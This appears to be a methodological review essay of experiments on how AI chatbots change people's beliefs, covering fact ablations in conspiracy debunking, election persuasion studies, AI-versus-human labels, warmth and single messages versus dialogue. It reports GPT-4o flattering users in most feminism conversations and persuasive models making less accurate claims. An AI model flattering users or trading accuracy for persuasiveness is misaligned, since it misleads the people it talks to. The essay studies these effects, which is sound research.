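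They also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By this measure, the Just-the-Facts result is about nine times as probable if there is no difference from the baseline as if there is one. But the factor depends on how large a difference the researchers thought plausible in advance. It fell to about five when they halved the assumed difference and rose to about eighteen when they doubled it. The interval is a safer guide because it depends much less on that choice.

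The experiment also lowered rapport but never raised it above the baseline, so it didn't measure how much extra warmth could add to a version that kept all the facts. Even the Just-the-Facts model was presumably civil, and if people need only basic courtesy before they will listen, every version may have been courteous enough.

### What went out with the facts

The No Facts instructions removed evidence, logical criticism, alternative explanations, expert opinion and references all at once. Costello and colleagues call this a "bundle" and say that readers should take "facts" to mean a set of related properties. With a believer in the moon-landing hoax, the No Facts model could not mention the rod in the flag, which is a specific fact, or ask how thousands of people could have kept the secret, which is mostly reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show whether the believer needs to hear the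 fact or whether the question would be enough.

The instructions also added content, because the model filled its three replies with analogies and appeals to feeling. If participants found the analogies patronising, part of the 7.2-point loss came from them rather than from the missing evidence. A version in which the model said "I believe this theory is false" and then chatted pleasantly would have been a cleaner comparison, though the conversation would have been very unnatural.

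After the second rating, the researchers asked participants to explain why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. In the No Facts condition, 24% complained that the AI was superficial or off topic, compared with 4% in the other conditions. One wrote, "The AI didn't really address my questions." About 13% of the No Facts group seemed to think that the AI agreed with them, compared with 7.5% in the other conditions, even though the researchers had instructed it to say that the theory was false.

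These complaints matter for the interaction explanation because the rapport scores describe how the AI wrote, and participants may have felt differently. Someone who asks about the waving flag and gets a warm story about buried treasure may feel ignored. So the No Facts condition may have made the conversation worse as well as weakening the argument, even though the rapport score hardly changed.

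This would be hard to avoid, because responding properly to someone's reasons for a belief usually means saying something about whether those reasons are good. The eight conditions did not include the opposite case, in which a model recites solid evidence against the theory but ignores what the participant said. Until someone tries that, it is safest to say that No Facts removed "a relevant, reasoned answer".

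One flaw works in the other direction: the model sometimes broke its instructions and made an argument. For example, it asked someone who believed in an ancient ruling group how people could keep world-changing secrets for centuries when a few friends struggle to keep a small one. This is a fairly good argument, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. Individual cases prove little, because another person's rating fell from 85 to 10 after the message about buried treasure. But if such arguments helped, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have persuaded people even less, and the 7.2-point difference understates the effect of arguments.

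### The 3.8 points that remained

Belief still fell by 3.8 points in the No Facts condition. Some of that drop is probably drift rather than an effect of warmth, stories or deference, since ratings can fall a little without any persuasion. Study 1 had no control dialogue, but in Study 2 the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points.

Subtracting the 1.4-point drift from both figures leaves 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the baseline, so the version without facts kept about a quarter of the effect. Without the subtraction, the share is about a third. The 95% interval for the fall in No Facts runs from 1.4 to 6.3 points. Its lower end equals the drift, so the data are compatible with No Facts having had no effect.

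This comparison is between two studies, and random assignment makes groups comparable only within a study. Study 2 used a newer model, GPT-5.2, recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and used different instructions for summarising people's beliefs. The drift in Study 1 could also easily have been a point higher or lower, which is a lot when only 3.8 points need explaining.

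The remaining effect counts against one version of the source explanation, that people simply adopt the opinion of an impartial machine. The researchers told No Facts participants that the AI was neutral, just as they told baseline participants, and instructed the model to state its verdict. Under that version, these conditions should have been enough to produce a large effect, but even the top of the interval, 6.3 points, is well below the baseline's 10.9.

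People may still defer to the AI about particular facts, such as the temperature of burning steel or the contents of a Pentagon memo. No Facts removed both the facts and any trust people would have placed in them, so the result is consistent with participants reasoning carefully from what the AI tells them or being impressed by a confident display of knowledge.

### The same test in two elections

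Conspiracy theories are unusual in that the evidence mostly points one way. Choosing between two candidates is a matter of preference, and an advocate can say true and favourable things about either. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether facts also matter in persuading voters, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

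Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with an AI that supported one of them. In Canada, the scale ran from Mark Carney at 0 to Pierre Poilievre at 100. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in ratings after the conversation between people whose AI supported Poilievre and people whose AI supported Carney. This measure avoids the problem of drift, because changes unrelated to which candidate the AI supported should be equal in both groups.

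For half of the Canadian conversations, the researchers told the model to "Keep it general and don't use specific facts" about the candidate's qualifications or policies. The Polish study had a similar no-facts version.

| | Participants in the analysis | Gap with facts | Reduction without facts (95% interval) | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 4.2 points |
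| Poland | 2,118, across four versions | 9.9 points | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) | 2.2 points |

Removing facts reduced the effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. The reduction in *Just the Facts* was 66%, which is surprisingly close given how much the topics differ. The Canadian instructions were also milder because they didn't forbid reasoning, although they left out the baseline's request to address the voter's concerns and counter her arguments. When Lin and colleagues had two language models code the transcripts, they found less evidence in the no-facts conversations, but also fewer thought-provoking questions and fewer attempts to answer objections in advance, so here too the instructions changed more than the facts.

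The ban also didn't remove every factual claim. The claims that the Canadian no-facts model still made scored about five points lower for accuracy, on a scale of 100, than the baseline model's. This decline in accuracy probably isn't what made the no-facts model less persuasive, because the effect shrank even more in Poland, where the data show no clear difference in accuracy.

The Polish experiment included a rough counterpart to Just-the-Facts, a version in which the AI did not personalise its messages. Its transcripts showed less rapport-building, storytelling and empathetic listening, yet the effect fell by only 1.6 points. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.9, but it fits the same pattern, in which cutting facts reduced the effect more than cutting the social side did.

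The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, talking with the AI that supported Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it used facts and by 2.5 when it didn't. For Carney, the difference between the two versions was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In Poland, the researchers found no reliable difference in first-round voting intentions for either candidate. Voting intention can miss changes in opinion, since someone can rate a candidate ten points higher without switching to him. The study may also have had too few people who were close to switching to detect a difference.

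According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects didn't depend on its seeming impartial. The AI presented facts while advocating for one candidate, and voters moved towards whichever candidate it supported.

### Telling the AI how to persuade

Researchers can also ask the AI for more of an ingredient, rather than removing it, and see whether the effect grows. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK across three experiments, more than any debunking study.

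Each participant rated a few statements about one political issue, explained their view in writing, and then talked with one of 19 language models. The 707 issues covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation. Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers then compared participants' views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

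The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The information version told it to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, show that similar people agreed, use the techniques of parliamentary debate, or choose freely among all the strategies. The last two used methods that have worked well for human persuaders. In deep canvassing, the model first draws out and listens to the participant's views. In moral reframing, it ties the policy to values the participant already holds, as when someone defends environmental rules to a conservative by talking about purity or patriotism.

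The information version moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic version's 8.3. The next-best strategy beat the basic version by about 1.4 points. Telling the model to use deep canvassing or moral reframing moved opinion significantly less than giving it no strategy.

The results for facts agree with those from the ablations and are much more precise. With so many participants, the interval for the advantage of the information version runs only from 1.8 to 2.8 points. An experiment the size of Study 1 could easily have missed a difference this small.

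The two-point advantage is much smaller than the drop of six or seven points from removing facts in the other studies, but the basic version already contained many facts. Language models use evidence by default when told to persuade, so the information version tested the effect of adding more facts. The instructions did change the transcripts as expected. The version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. A smaller share of those claims was accurate, 62% compared with 78% under the other instructions.

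The poor results for deep canvassing are weaker evidence about rapport than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an instruction to canvass deeply, and a text exchange with a model following it may have little in common with a patient conversation on someone's doorstep. The conversations also averaged only seven turns, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had fewer left for making its case. Listening may have increased persuasion, but by less than the loss of argument reduced it. Moral reframing may have a similar problem, because a model told to talk about values may present less evidence. To test warmth or values properly, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the amount of argument fixed.

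### Values and information together

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison. Before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI tailored its case to the information behind their claim for some participants and to their values for others. Both versions reduced belief compared with a control dialogue, with no significant difference between them.

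The AI fact-checked the participant's claim in both versions, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting a factual correction. It therefore doesn't show that facts are unimportant, even though the appeal to values did as well as the appeal to information. Values may have worked here, after failing in the British study, because they accompanied the facts instead of displacing them. The lack of a significant difference is also consistent with a modest advantage for either version.

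Hopkins and colleagues also found that both dialogues did better than a simple statement that the election claim was incorrect. As in No Facts, a verdict without supporting reasons was less effective than a conversation that gave them.

### How to read the next ablation

Suppose a new paper reports that a chatbot persuades just as well without humour, and concludes that humour doesn't matter. A reader can first check the transcripts to see how much humour the researchers removed. If the ordinary version made only one joke in every ten conversations, they removed almost nothing, so the effect would barely change even if humour does matter. It also helps to know whether participants noticed the humour, since another model may rate a chatbot as humorous when people don't find it funny.

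The transcripts may show other changes. A model that stops joking might also write longer replies or offer more evidence, and this could hide any persuasion lost with the jokes, as the extra claims might have done in Just-the-Facts. If the effect on beliefs had shrunk instead, the reader would want to know what replaced the jokes, because an awkward substitute can itself make the model less persuasive.

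The interpretation of a study also depends on the size of the difference it could have detected. Suppose the ordinary chatbot reduces belief by 10 points and the humourless one by 9, and the interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 5 points better without humour. Humour could then account for most of the effect or for none of it, which the interval shows and a p-value above 0.05 doesn't. The 10-point reduction should also be measured against a control group in the same experiment, because a remaining effect of two or three points can't be interpreted without one.

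Participants who drop out partway through can also distort the comparison. If bored participants abandon the humourless chatbot, those who remain may be the most interested in the evidence, which would make that chatbot look more persuasive than it is. In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, only 2.9% of participants dropped out after starting the conversation, and the rates were similar in every condition.

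Costello and colleagues registered their main comparisons between conditions before collecting the data, but devised their analyses of the transcripts afterwards. The finding that No Facts reduced belief by less than the baseline therefore comes from a planned test, but the researchers developed their account of what the model did differently in those conversations after they knew this result.

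## Varying who the AI seems to be and how warmly it speaks

To test whether people change their minds partly because they are talking to a machine, researchers can give everyone the same chatbot, with the same instructions, and tell a randomly chosen half that it is human. If a believer in a moon-landing hoax lowers her belief rating partly because a machine told her about the rod holding up the flag, she should lower it less when she thinks a person told her. Another experiment keeps the label the same and varies the chatbot's warmth, to see whether a warmer version of the same case persuades more.

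Neither experiment can keep the words exactly the same in a live conversation, because the model responds to each participant's last message and participants may write differently to a machine than to a person. A label can therefore change which replies participants get as well as how they take a given reply.

### An AI or an expert

Boissin and colleagues varied both identity and tone in the same study. They told participants they would be talking to either an AI or an "expert", and separately instructed GPT-4o to write either neutrally or much as a person would. Testing all four combinations also let them check whether a human tone helps only when people think the speaker is human. Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory, and the other 449 discussed a different kind of belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

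Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, alone or in combination. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, which is less decisive than it sounds because it compares a statistical model containing six extra terms (the label, the tone and their interactions) with a model that has none of them. A factor of nine for each term would produce that total, and a factor of nine is about as strong as the evidence that the Just-the-Facts version matched the baseline.

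Some participants didn't believe the label. At the end of the study, 45% of the expert group described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If a third of people don't believe a label, a true difference of 6 points will show up as only 4. Leaving out the suspicious participants didn't change the result, but the groups being compared were then no longer fully randomized, because the conversation itself may have made some people suspicious. Dropout was also high, at 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group. The result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

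In an interview for Dolan's (2025) *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautioned that source effects could still matter in other settings, though they weren't a limiting factor in this one. Her team planned to test an AI that participants had reason to distrust.

### Two studies in which the label mattered

Ballot and colleagues followed much the same procedure with COVID-19 conspiracy theories and got a different result. They told participants in the human-label group that their chat partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, they delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. The 95% interval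 for the difference runs from 2.6 to 9.2 points.

The exclusions may have widened this gap. The researchers removed and replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of everyone who was told so. They removed no comparable group from the AI condition. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and starting belief, but they may have been harder to fool in general. Including them would shrink the gap from 6 points to about 4 if their beliefs had moved only as far as the AI group's, and to less than 2 if their beliefs hadn't moved at all.

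*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Geoff Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, that suggest the opposite. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that argued for the side they had rejected. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a fellow participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also argued back less, disagreeing less openly, using fewer words such as "but" and "however", and giving fewer reasons for their own position.

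Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people often said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded, so they may see little point in arguing with it. Arguing would have made them think of more reasons for their original view, and without those reasons they were easier to persuade.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing how much people wanted to argue. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, people argued more and the AI label's advantage shrank. When participants received a message they couldn't answer, the AI label lost its advantage, Tomaino reports. This is better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion, because unconvinced people argue more. But the changes may have had other effects, such as making an AI that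 could be persuaded seem less sure of its facts.

Two other findings fit Tomaino's result, though each has a limitation. According to the magazine Reason, participants in a debating experiment moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. But they formed that belief themselves, and some may have decided they had debated an AI because that made having conceded easier to accept. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports Lu and Tormala's finding that people were more receptive to an opposing position when it seemed to come from an AI, but people can be willing to hear a view without adopting it.

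### Why the results might differ

The three sets of experiments used different topics and different supposed humans.

| | Topic | Supposed human | More persuasive label | Arguing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other beliefs that experts reject | An "expert" | No clear difference | No clear difference in argumentative wording |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human | No clear difference in participants' own ratings |
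| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Another participant | AI | Less with an AI |

Arguing back probably protects an opinion better than it protects a factual belief. Someone who prefers morning exercise can keep finding reasons for it, and no fact the chatbot cites will prove them wrong. When someone who thinks the moon landing was faked brings up the missing stars in the photographs, the chatbot has another claim to refute. A label that discourages arguing back could therefore have a large effect on how much people change their opinions, but very little effect on whether they give up conspiracy theories.

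Who the supposed human is may also matter. A fellow participant seems open to persuasion, but an expert who has come to correct a mistake seems about as hard to persuade as an AI. Boissin's participants may therefore have had equally little reason to argue with the expert or the AI. The expert's credentials could also have offset any advantage the AI gained from seeming impartial, in which case credentials and apparent impartiality could both have mattered without producing a difference between the groups.

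Neither account explains Ballot and colleagues' result. Their students and trainees were closer to peers than to experts, so Tomaino's account would predict an advantage for the AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, where the stakes are personal, and that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the time they collected their data. They also recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, who may have expected a chatbot to repeat the official position. None of the three studies varied both the topic and the supposed human, so these explanations are still guesses.

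Debunking consistently reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a meaningful amount, whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a person. The AI label can't produce most of the effect if people who believe they are talking to a trainee social worker change their minds as much or more.

### Trust before the conversation and distrust created by a warning

Participants given the same label may still differ in how much they trust AI. Costello and colleagues' pooled analysis of 2,594 people measured this trust by participants' agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT".

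The dialogue reduced belief by a further 2.13 points (95% interval 1.09 to 3.16) for each additional point of trust on the seven-point scale. For participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average, it still reduced belief by 10.7 points (8.3 to 13.1).

The effect is large even at fairly low trust, but trust seems to matter more across the whole scale. If the relationship is linear, someone at the top would move almost 13 points further than someone at the bottom. The result for people one standard deviation below average also doesn't show what would happen with someone who distrusts AI completely. When participants explained their reactions in Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't fallen were more likely to complain that the AI was biased or untrustworthy.

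Participants brought their own level of trust, so this analysis can't show that trust caused the difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to a causal test by making randomly chosen participants more suspicious. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief about economics that most academic economists consider mistaken, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

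Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models have biases, which companies try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. To strengthen this warning, the researchers also showed half of this last group a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, beside a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

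On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest one, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Both effects differed significantly from that of the message about bias in general, so participants seem to have reacted mainly to the suggestion that the AI favoured the other side. Among people who had held the mistaken view strongly, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest one.

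People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing the AI or losing interest. Tomaino found the reverse, with participants arguing less and being persuaded more. In both cases, what participants believed about the AI affected how hard they resisted.

In the Overt condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds and found no detectable loss of persuasion. A 28% reduction, the size DiGiuseppe and Robison found, would have been about 3 points there, but the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The Overt result therefore rules out that the AI's persuasiveness depends mostly on seeming neutral, but seeming neutral could still contribute that much. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was also more pointed, since people can accept that an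 AI is trying to persuade them without thinking it belongs to the other party.

### Flattery in nearly every conversation

Warmth can turn into flattery, which researchers call sycophancy in language models. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, looked for its effects in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers never told the model to persuade. In some conversations they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, in others that it had not gone far enough, and in the rest they didn't tell it which side to take.

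Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" model moved 0.96 points towards that view, and people who talked to the "too far" model moved 0.38 points the other way. The model without an assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether each conversation was sycophantic. They defined a sycophantic model as one that protects the user's self-image so thoroughly that it never really challenges their opinion. It might agree outright or disagree so gently that the disagreement has no force. Gemini classified 98% of conversations without an assigned stance as sycophantic, and about 87% of the others.

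Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change (−0.05 points, standard error 0.25). But after sycophantic conversations, participants rated the AI as more aligned with them and more persuasive, and they reported more positive feelings about the conversation. Persuasiveness ratings also barely differed between the three versions of the model, although the versions had changed opinions by quite different amounts. Asking people how persuasive a chatbot was is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they changed their minds.

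It would be easy to conclude that flattery makes conversations pleasant without making them persuasive. But the study could hardly have detected an effect on persuasion, because flattery was almost always present. Imagine trying to find out whether heating helps pupils learn by comparing schools in a country where nearly every classroom is heated. The few cold classrooms would carry the whole comparison, and they would probably be unusual in other ways. The amount of information in such a comparison depends on how evenly the cases divide:

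information ∝ number of conversations × share with flattery × share without it

The comparison is most informative when half the conversations are sycophantic and half are not, because that maximizes the product of the two shares. About 91% of the 452 conversations were sycophantic, so the comparison is only as informative as one with about 150 conversations split evenly. Among conversations without an assigned stance, 98% were sycophantic, which makes that comparison only as informative as one with about 11 conversations split evenly.

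The standard error gives a 95% interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, which is wider than the whole effect of the "too far" model. The coefficient also appears to use the original scale, on which higher numbers mean "too far". If flattery made each model more persuasive for its own position, it would raise ratings in one group and lower them in another, and a single coefficient averaged across the groups could be near zero.

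The rare conversations without flattery create two more problems. The model may have stopped flattering people because they were hostile or held extreme views, and such people might have been harder to persuade anyway. A few coding errors can also make up much of a rare category. The rater agreed with a human coder about 92% of the time, averaged over everything it coded. If its error rate for sycophancy were 8%, it would have made about 36 mistakes, nearly as many as the 41 or so conversations it labelled as free of sycophancy.

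Frantzi and colleagues call these associations descriptive because they didn't assign sycophancy at random. To learn what effect sycophancy has, researchers would have to deliberately make some conversations more sycophantic than others.

### Raising warmth on purpose

Boissin and colleagues tried a mild version of this by giving GPT-4o a human-like tone, which made no detectable difference. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which a conversational manner did matter. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information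 more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

This is good evidence that a social cue can increase trust in a claim that doesn't deserve it. It is compatible with the debunking results because the situations differ. Liao and Sundar's participants asked a single question and had no reason to know the answer, so the assistant's manner was one of the few things they could judge. In a debunking dialogue, people discuss a theory they have already thought about, and they see several rounds of evidence. Liao and Sundar also measured a different outcome, how credible people found the information. Someone can find a reply credible without changing a belief they already hold.

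Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested social influence by giving some participants an AI companion. One AI agent tried to persuade 480 people, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to eat regular or balanced meals. For three quarters of them, a second agent, Yuu, joined the conversation as another target of persuasion. Yuu began by raising doubts and, in some conversations, gave in on the third of five turns. Some participants also had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand about another habit, such as sleep or exercise.

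The table shows how much participants' attitudes changed on a five-point scale, compared with people who had no companion.

| Companion | Difference in attitude change |
|---|---|
| Yuu gives in, after a friendly chat | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Yuu gives in, without a chat | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Yuu never gives in, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

The companion who gave in after a friendly chat did much better than the one who held out, by 0.63 points, but neither version in which Yuu gave in clearly beat having no companion. Most of the difference seems to come from the harm a stubborn companion does. That harm may not be purely social, because a companion who never gives in keeps voicing doubts about the advice, so participants hear more objections as well as seeing someone resist.

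The friendly chat provides a cleaner test of rapport. In both groups where Yuu gave in, the persuading agent had the same instructions and Yuu changed its mind at the same point. People who had chatted with Yuu first changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more. They built rapport with Yuu but heard the arguments from the other agent, so adding warmth didn't require removing any arguments. However, the chat added five turns about healthy habits, which may have made participants more inclined to improve theirs. Wanting to eat breakfast more often also differs from believing that the moon landings happened, and rapport may affect intentions more than factual beliefs.

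The best evidence on warmth from human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared AI with skilled people, including elite debaters. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on storytelling, appeals to what their partner cared about, or asking questions and listening to the answers than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on information, and they were 6.0 percentage points (4.4 to 7.6) less persuasive than the AI's. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so if they turned to listening when a partner seemed hard to persuade, the comparison would understate how persuasive listening can be.

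### Why warmth and labels are hard to isolate

Persuaders ordinarily differ in many ways at once. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 made more arguments, used longer words and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries, and participants found it more pleasant to talk to. Any of these differences could have contributed to its persuasive advantage.

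A prompt that asks for warmth can also change the argument, which creates the same confound on a smaller scale. The model may replace some evidence with sympathy, or concede that the flag does look odd before explaining the rod. It may also hedge, so that "the flag had a rod" becomes "many people think there may have been a rod". If the warmer version persuades no better, warmth may have helped while the weaker argument hurt. Instructions about the argument can also change warmth, as when the Just-the-Facts instructions reduced rapport without mentioning it. This confound also makes the poor result for the deep-canvassing prompt hard to interpret.

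Techniques that make a person seem considerate may not have the same effect when an AI uses them. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. When one person hedged or softened a statement, the other's next message tended to resemble it more closely in wording and tone, but when ChatGPT did so, the user's next message tended to resemble it less. This is a correlation, and similar wording isn't the same as agreement.

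Researchers can limit the problem by separating the argument from its delivery. Ballot and colleagues had one copy of the model write each reply and another rewrite it in a more human style. They did this under both labels to keep the style constant. The same method could produce a warm and a plain version of one argument, but researchers would still need to check that the second copy kept every claim and stated it just as firmly. In Ballot and colleagues' study, the rewriting also unintentionally made the replies less polite.

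Labels are harder to study because part of their effect may come from how people reply. A fixed message keeps the words constant but removes the chance to argue back, and Tomaino found that the AI label's advantage disappeared when he removed that chance. A study that uses a fixed message could therefore miss an effect that appears only in conversation. A live dialogue would capture that effect, but it can't separate a change in how people judge the AI's words from a change in what the person and the AI say to each other.

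Even a clear effect of the label wouldn't settle whether people responded to argument or to a social cue. Someone who sees no point in arguing with a machine may take in its reasons more fully, or may stop checking whether they are sound. Researchers could distinguish these responses by varying the label in Petty and Cacioppo's test, which compares strong and weak arguments. The strong arguments' advantage in persuasiveness should grow if the label makes people listen better and shrink if it makes them stop checking.

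## Testing whether the conversation itself matters

The chatbot has the believer's theory, her reasons for it and her rating of it before the conversation starts, so it could put its whole case into one message. If that message changed her mind as much as three rounds of chat, the back-and-forth would add nothing beyond the evidence it carries.

### One message instead of three rounds

In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare a full dialogue with a single message. Of the 903 believers in the analysis, 336 had the full dialogue, 364 read a single message and 203 had a control dialogue. The model wrote the message from the same instructions as the dialogue, plus a line telling it not to end with a question. Someone who believed the moon landing was a hoax would still learn that a rod held the flag out, but couldn't write back to ask why the photos show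 no stars.

| | Full dialogue | Single message | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief (points) | 14.6 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Started above 50 and finished below it | 23.1% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Factual claims by the AI | 44.1 | 19.0 | Not counted |
| Dropped out after starting | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Relative to the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so a large effect clearly doesn't require a conversation. But the conversation could still contribute anything from nothing to about two fifths of the effect, given that interval, and the study could reliably detect only a gap of 4.6 points or more.

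More people dropped out of the dialogue than out of the message condition, which could have made the dialogue look more effective than it was. When Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the dialogue's effect fell to 12.5 points, while the message's stayed at 10.3, or 82% of the dialogue's effect.

The message also contained fewer than half as many claims as the dialogue, which could account for the whole 2.8-point gap. The Concise result in Study 1 weakly suggests otherwise, but that study used an older model and different participants.

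### The same gap, described two ways

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In two of their British experiments on political issues, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) further than a message it wrote. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%).

These percentages take the message as the starting point, whereas the 79% takes the dialogue. Converting one to the other is simple:

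share kept by the message = 1 ÷ (1 + the conversation's advantage)

For GPT-4o this gives 1 ÷ 1.41, or 71%. The table shows all three comparisons on both scales, with effects measured against a control group. The British effects are approximate because they were calculated from the reported gaps.

| | Message (points) | Conversation (points) | Conversation's advantage | Share kept by the message |
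|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 27% | 79% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 | 41% | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 52% | 66% |

Both British figures fall well inside the 58% to 101% interval from the debunking study. In all three rows, most of the effect remains without conversation, as one paper stresses, and conversation adds a good deal, as the other emphasizes. The British experiments strengthen the evidence that the gap is real, because they were large enough to distinguish it clearly from zero.

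We would also expect a bigger gap in the British experiments because the conversations averaged nine minutes, while most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. In the debunking study, the message had no word limit and contained 19 claims on average, so it was a stronger alternative to the conversation.

### Giving everyone the same arguments

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to holding the content fixed. The trial, from the German research institute ZEW, asked Americans on a seven-point scale whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year. It excluded people who chose the midpoint and aimed to move everyone else towards it.

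Walter drew up ten arguments, five on each side. One group of 277 people read the list word for word. Another 287 talked with GPT-4o, which had the same list. A third group of 283 talked with a participant from the opposite side of the debate, who could use the list and would earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. Opinions moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, and no pair of groups differed significantly. Reading worked at least as well as conversation. People in both chat groups finished about 0.13 scale points further from the midpoint than readers did, a difference on the edge of significance. The movement among those who talked with a human wasn't itself significant.

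Participants enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it best addressed their concerns, but it didn't persuade them more. This is evidence against the idea that dialogue persuades people by making them feel heard, at least on a question like immigration levels.

The three groups had access to the same arguments but didn't receive the same number. The AI conversations used a median of four of the ten listed arguments and the human conversations a median of two, while the readers saw all ten. Conversation could therefore have made each argument more persuasive even though the overall effect was similar across groups. The readers also saw both sides of the debate, which may be especially effective at moving people toward the middle. Because there was no untreated group, some of the movement in all three groups could also be regression to the mean.

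Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, matched the content more closely. Participants learned the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Software tracked which facts the chatbot had mentioned, and participants couldn't finish until the chatbot had covered all five.

Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay. Only 4 in each group said they were more likely to act. The design is good, but the groups were tiny, and the researchers asked people whether their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. Such reports can be unreliable, as people in the same study who played the game reported learning less than the essay readers but scored higher on a quiz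 the next day.

### Comparisons that could easily miss a gap

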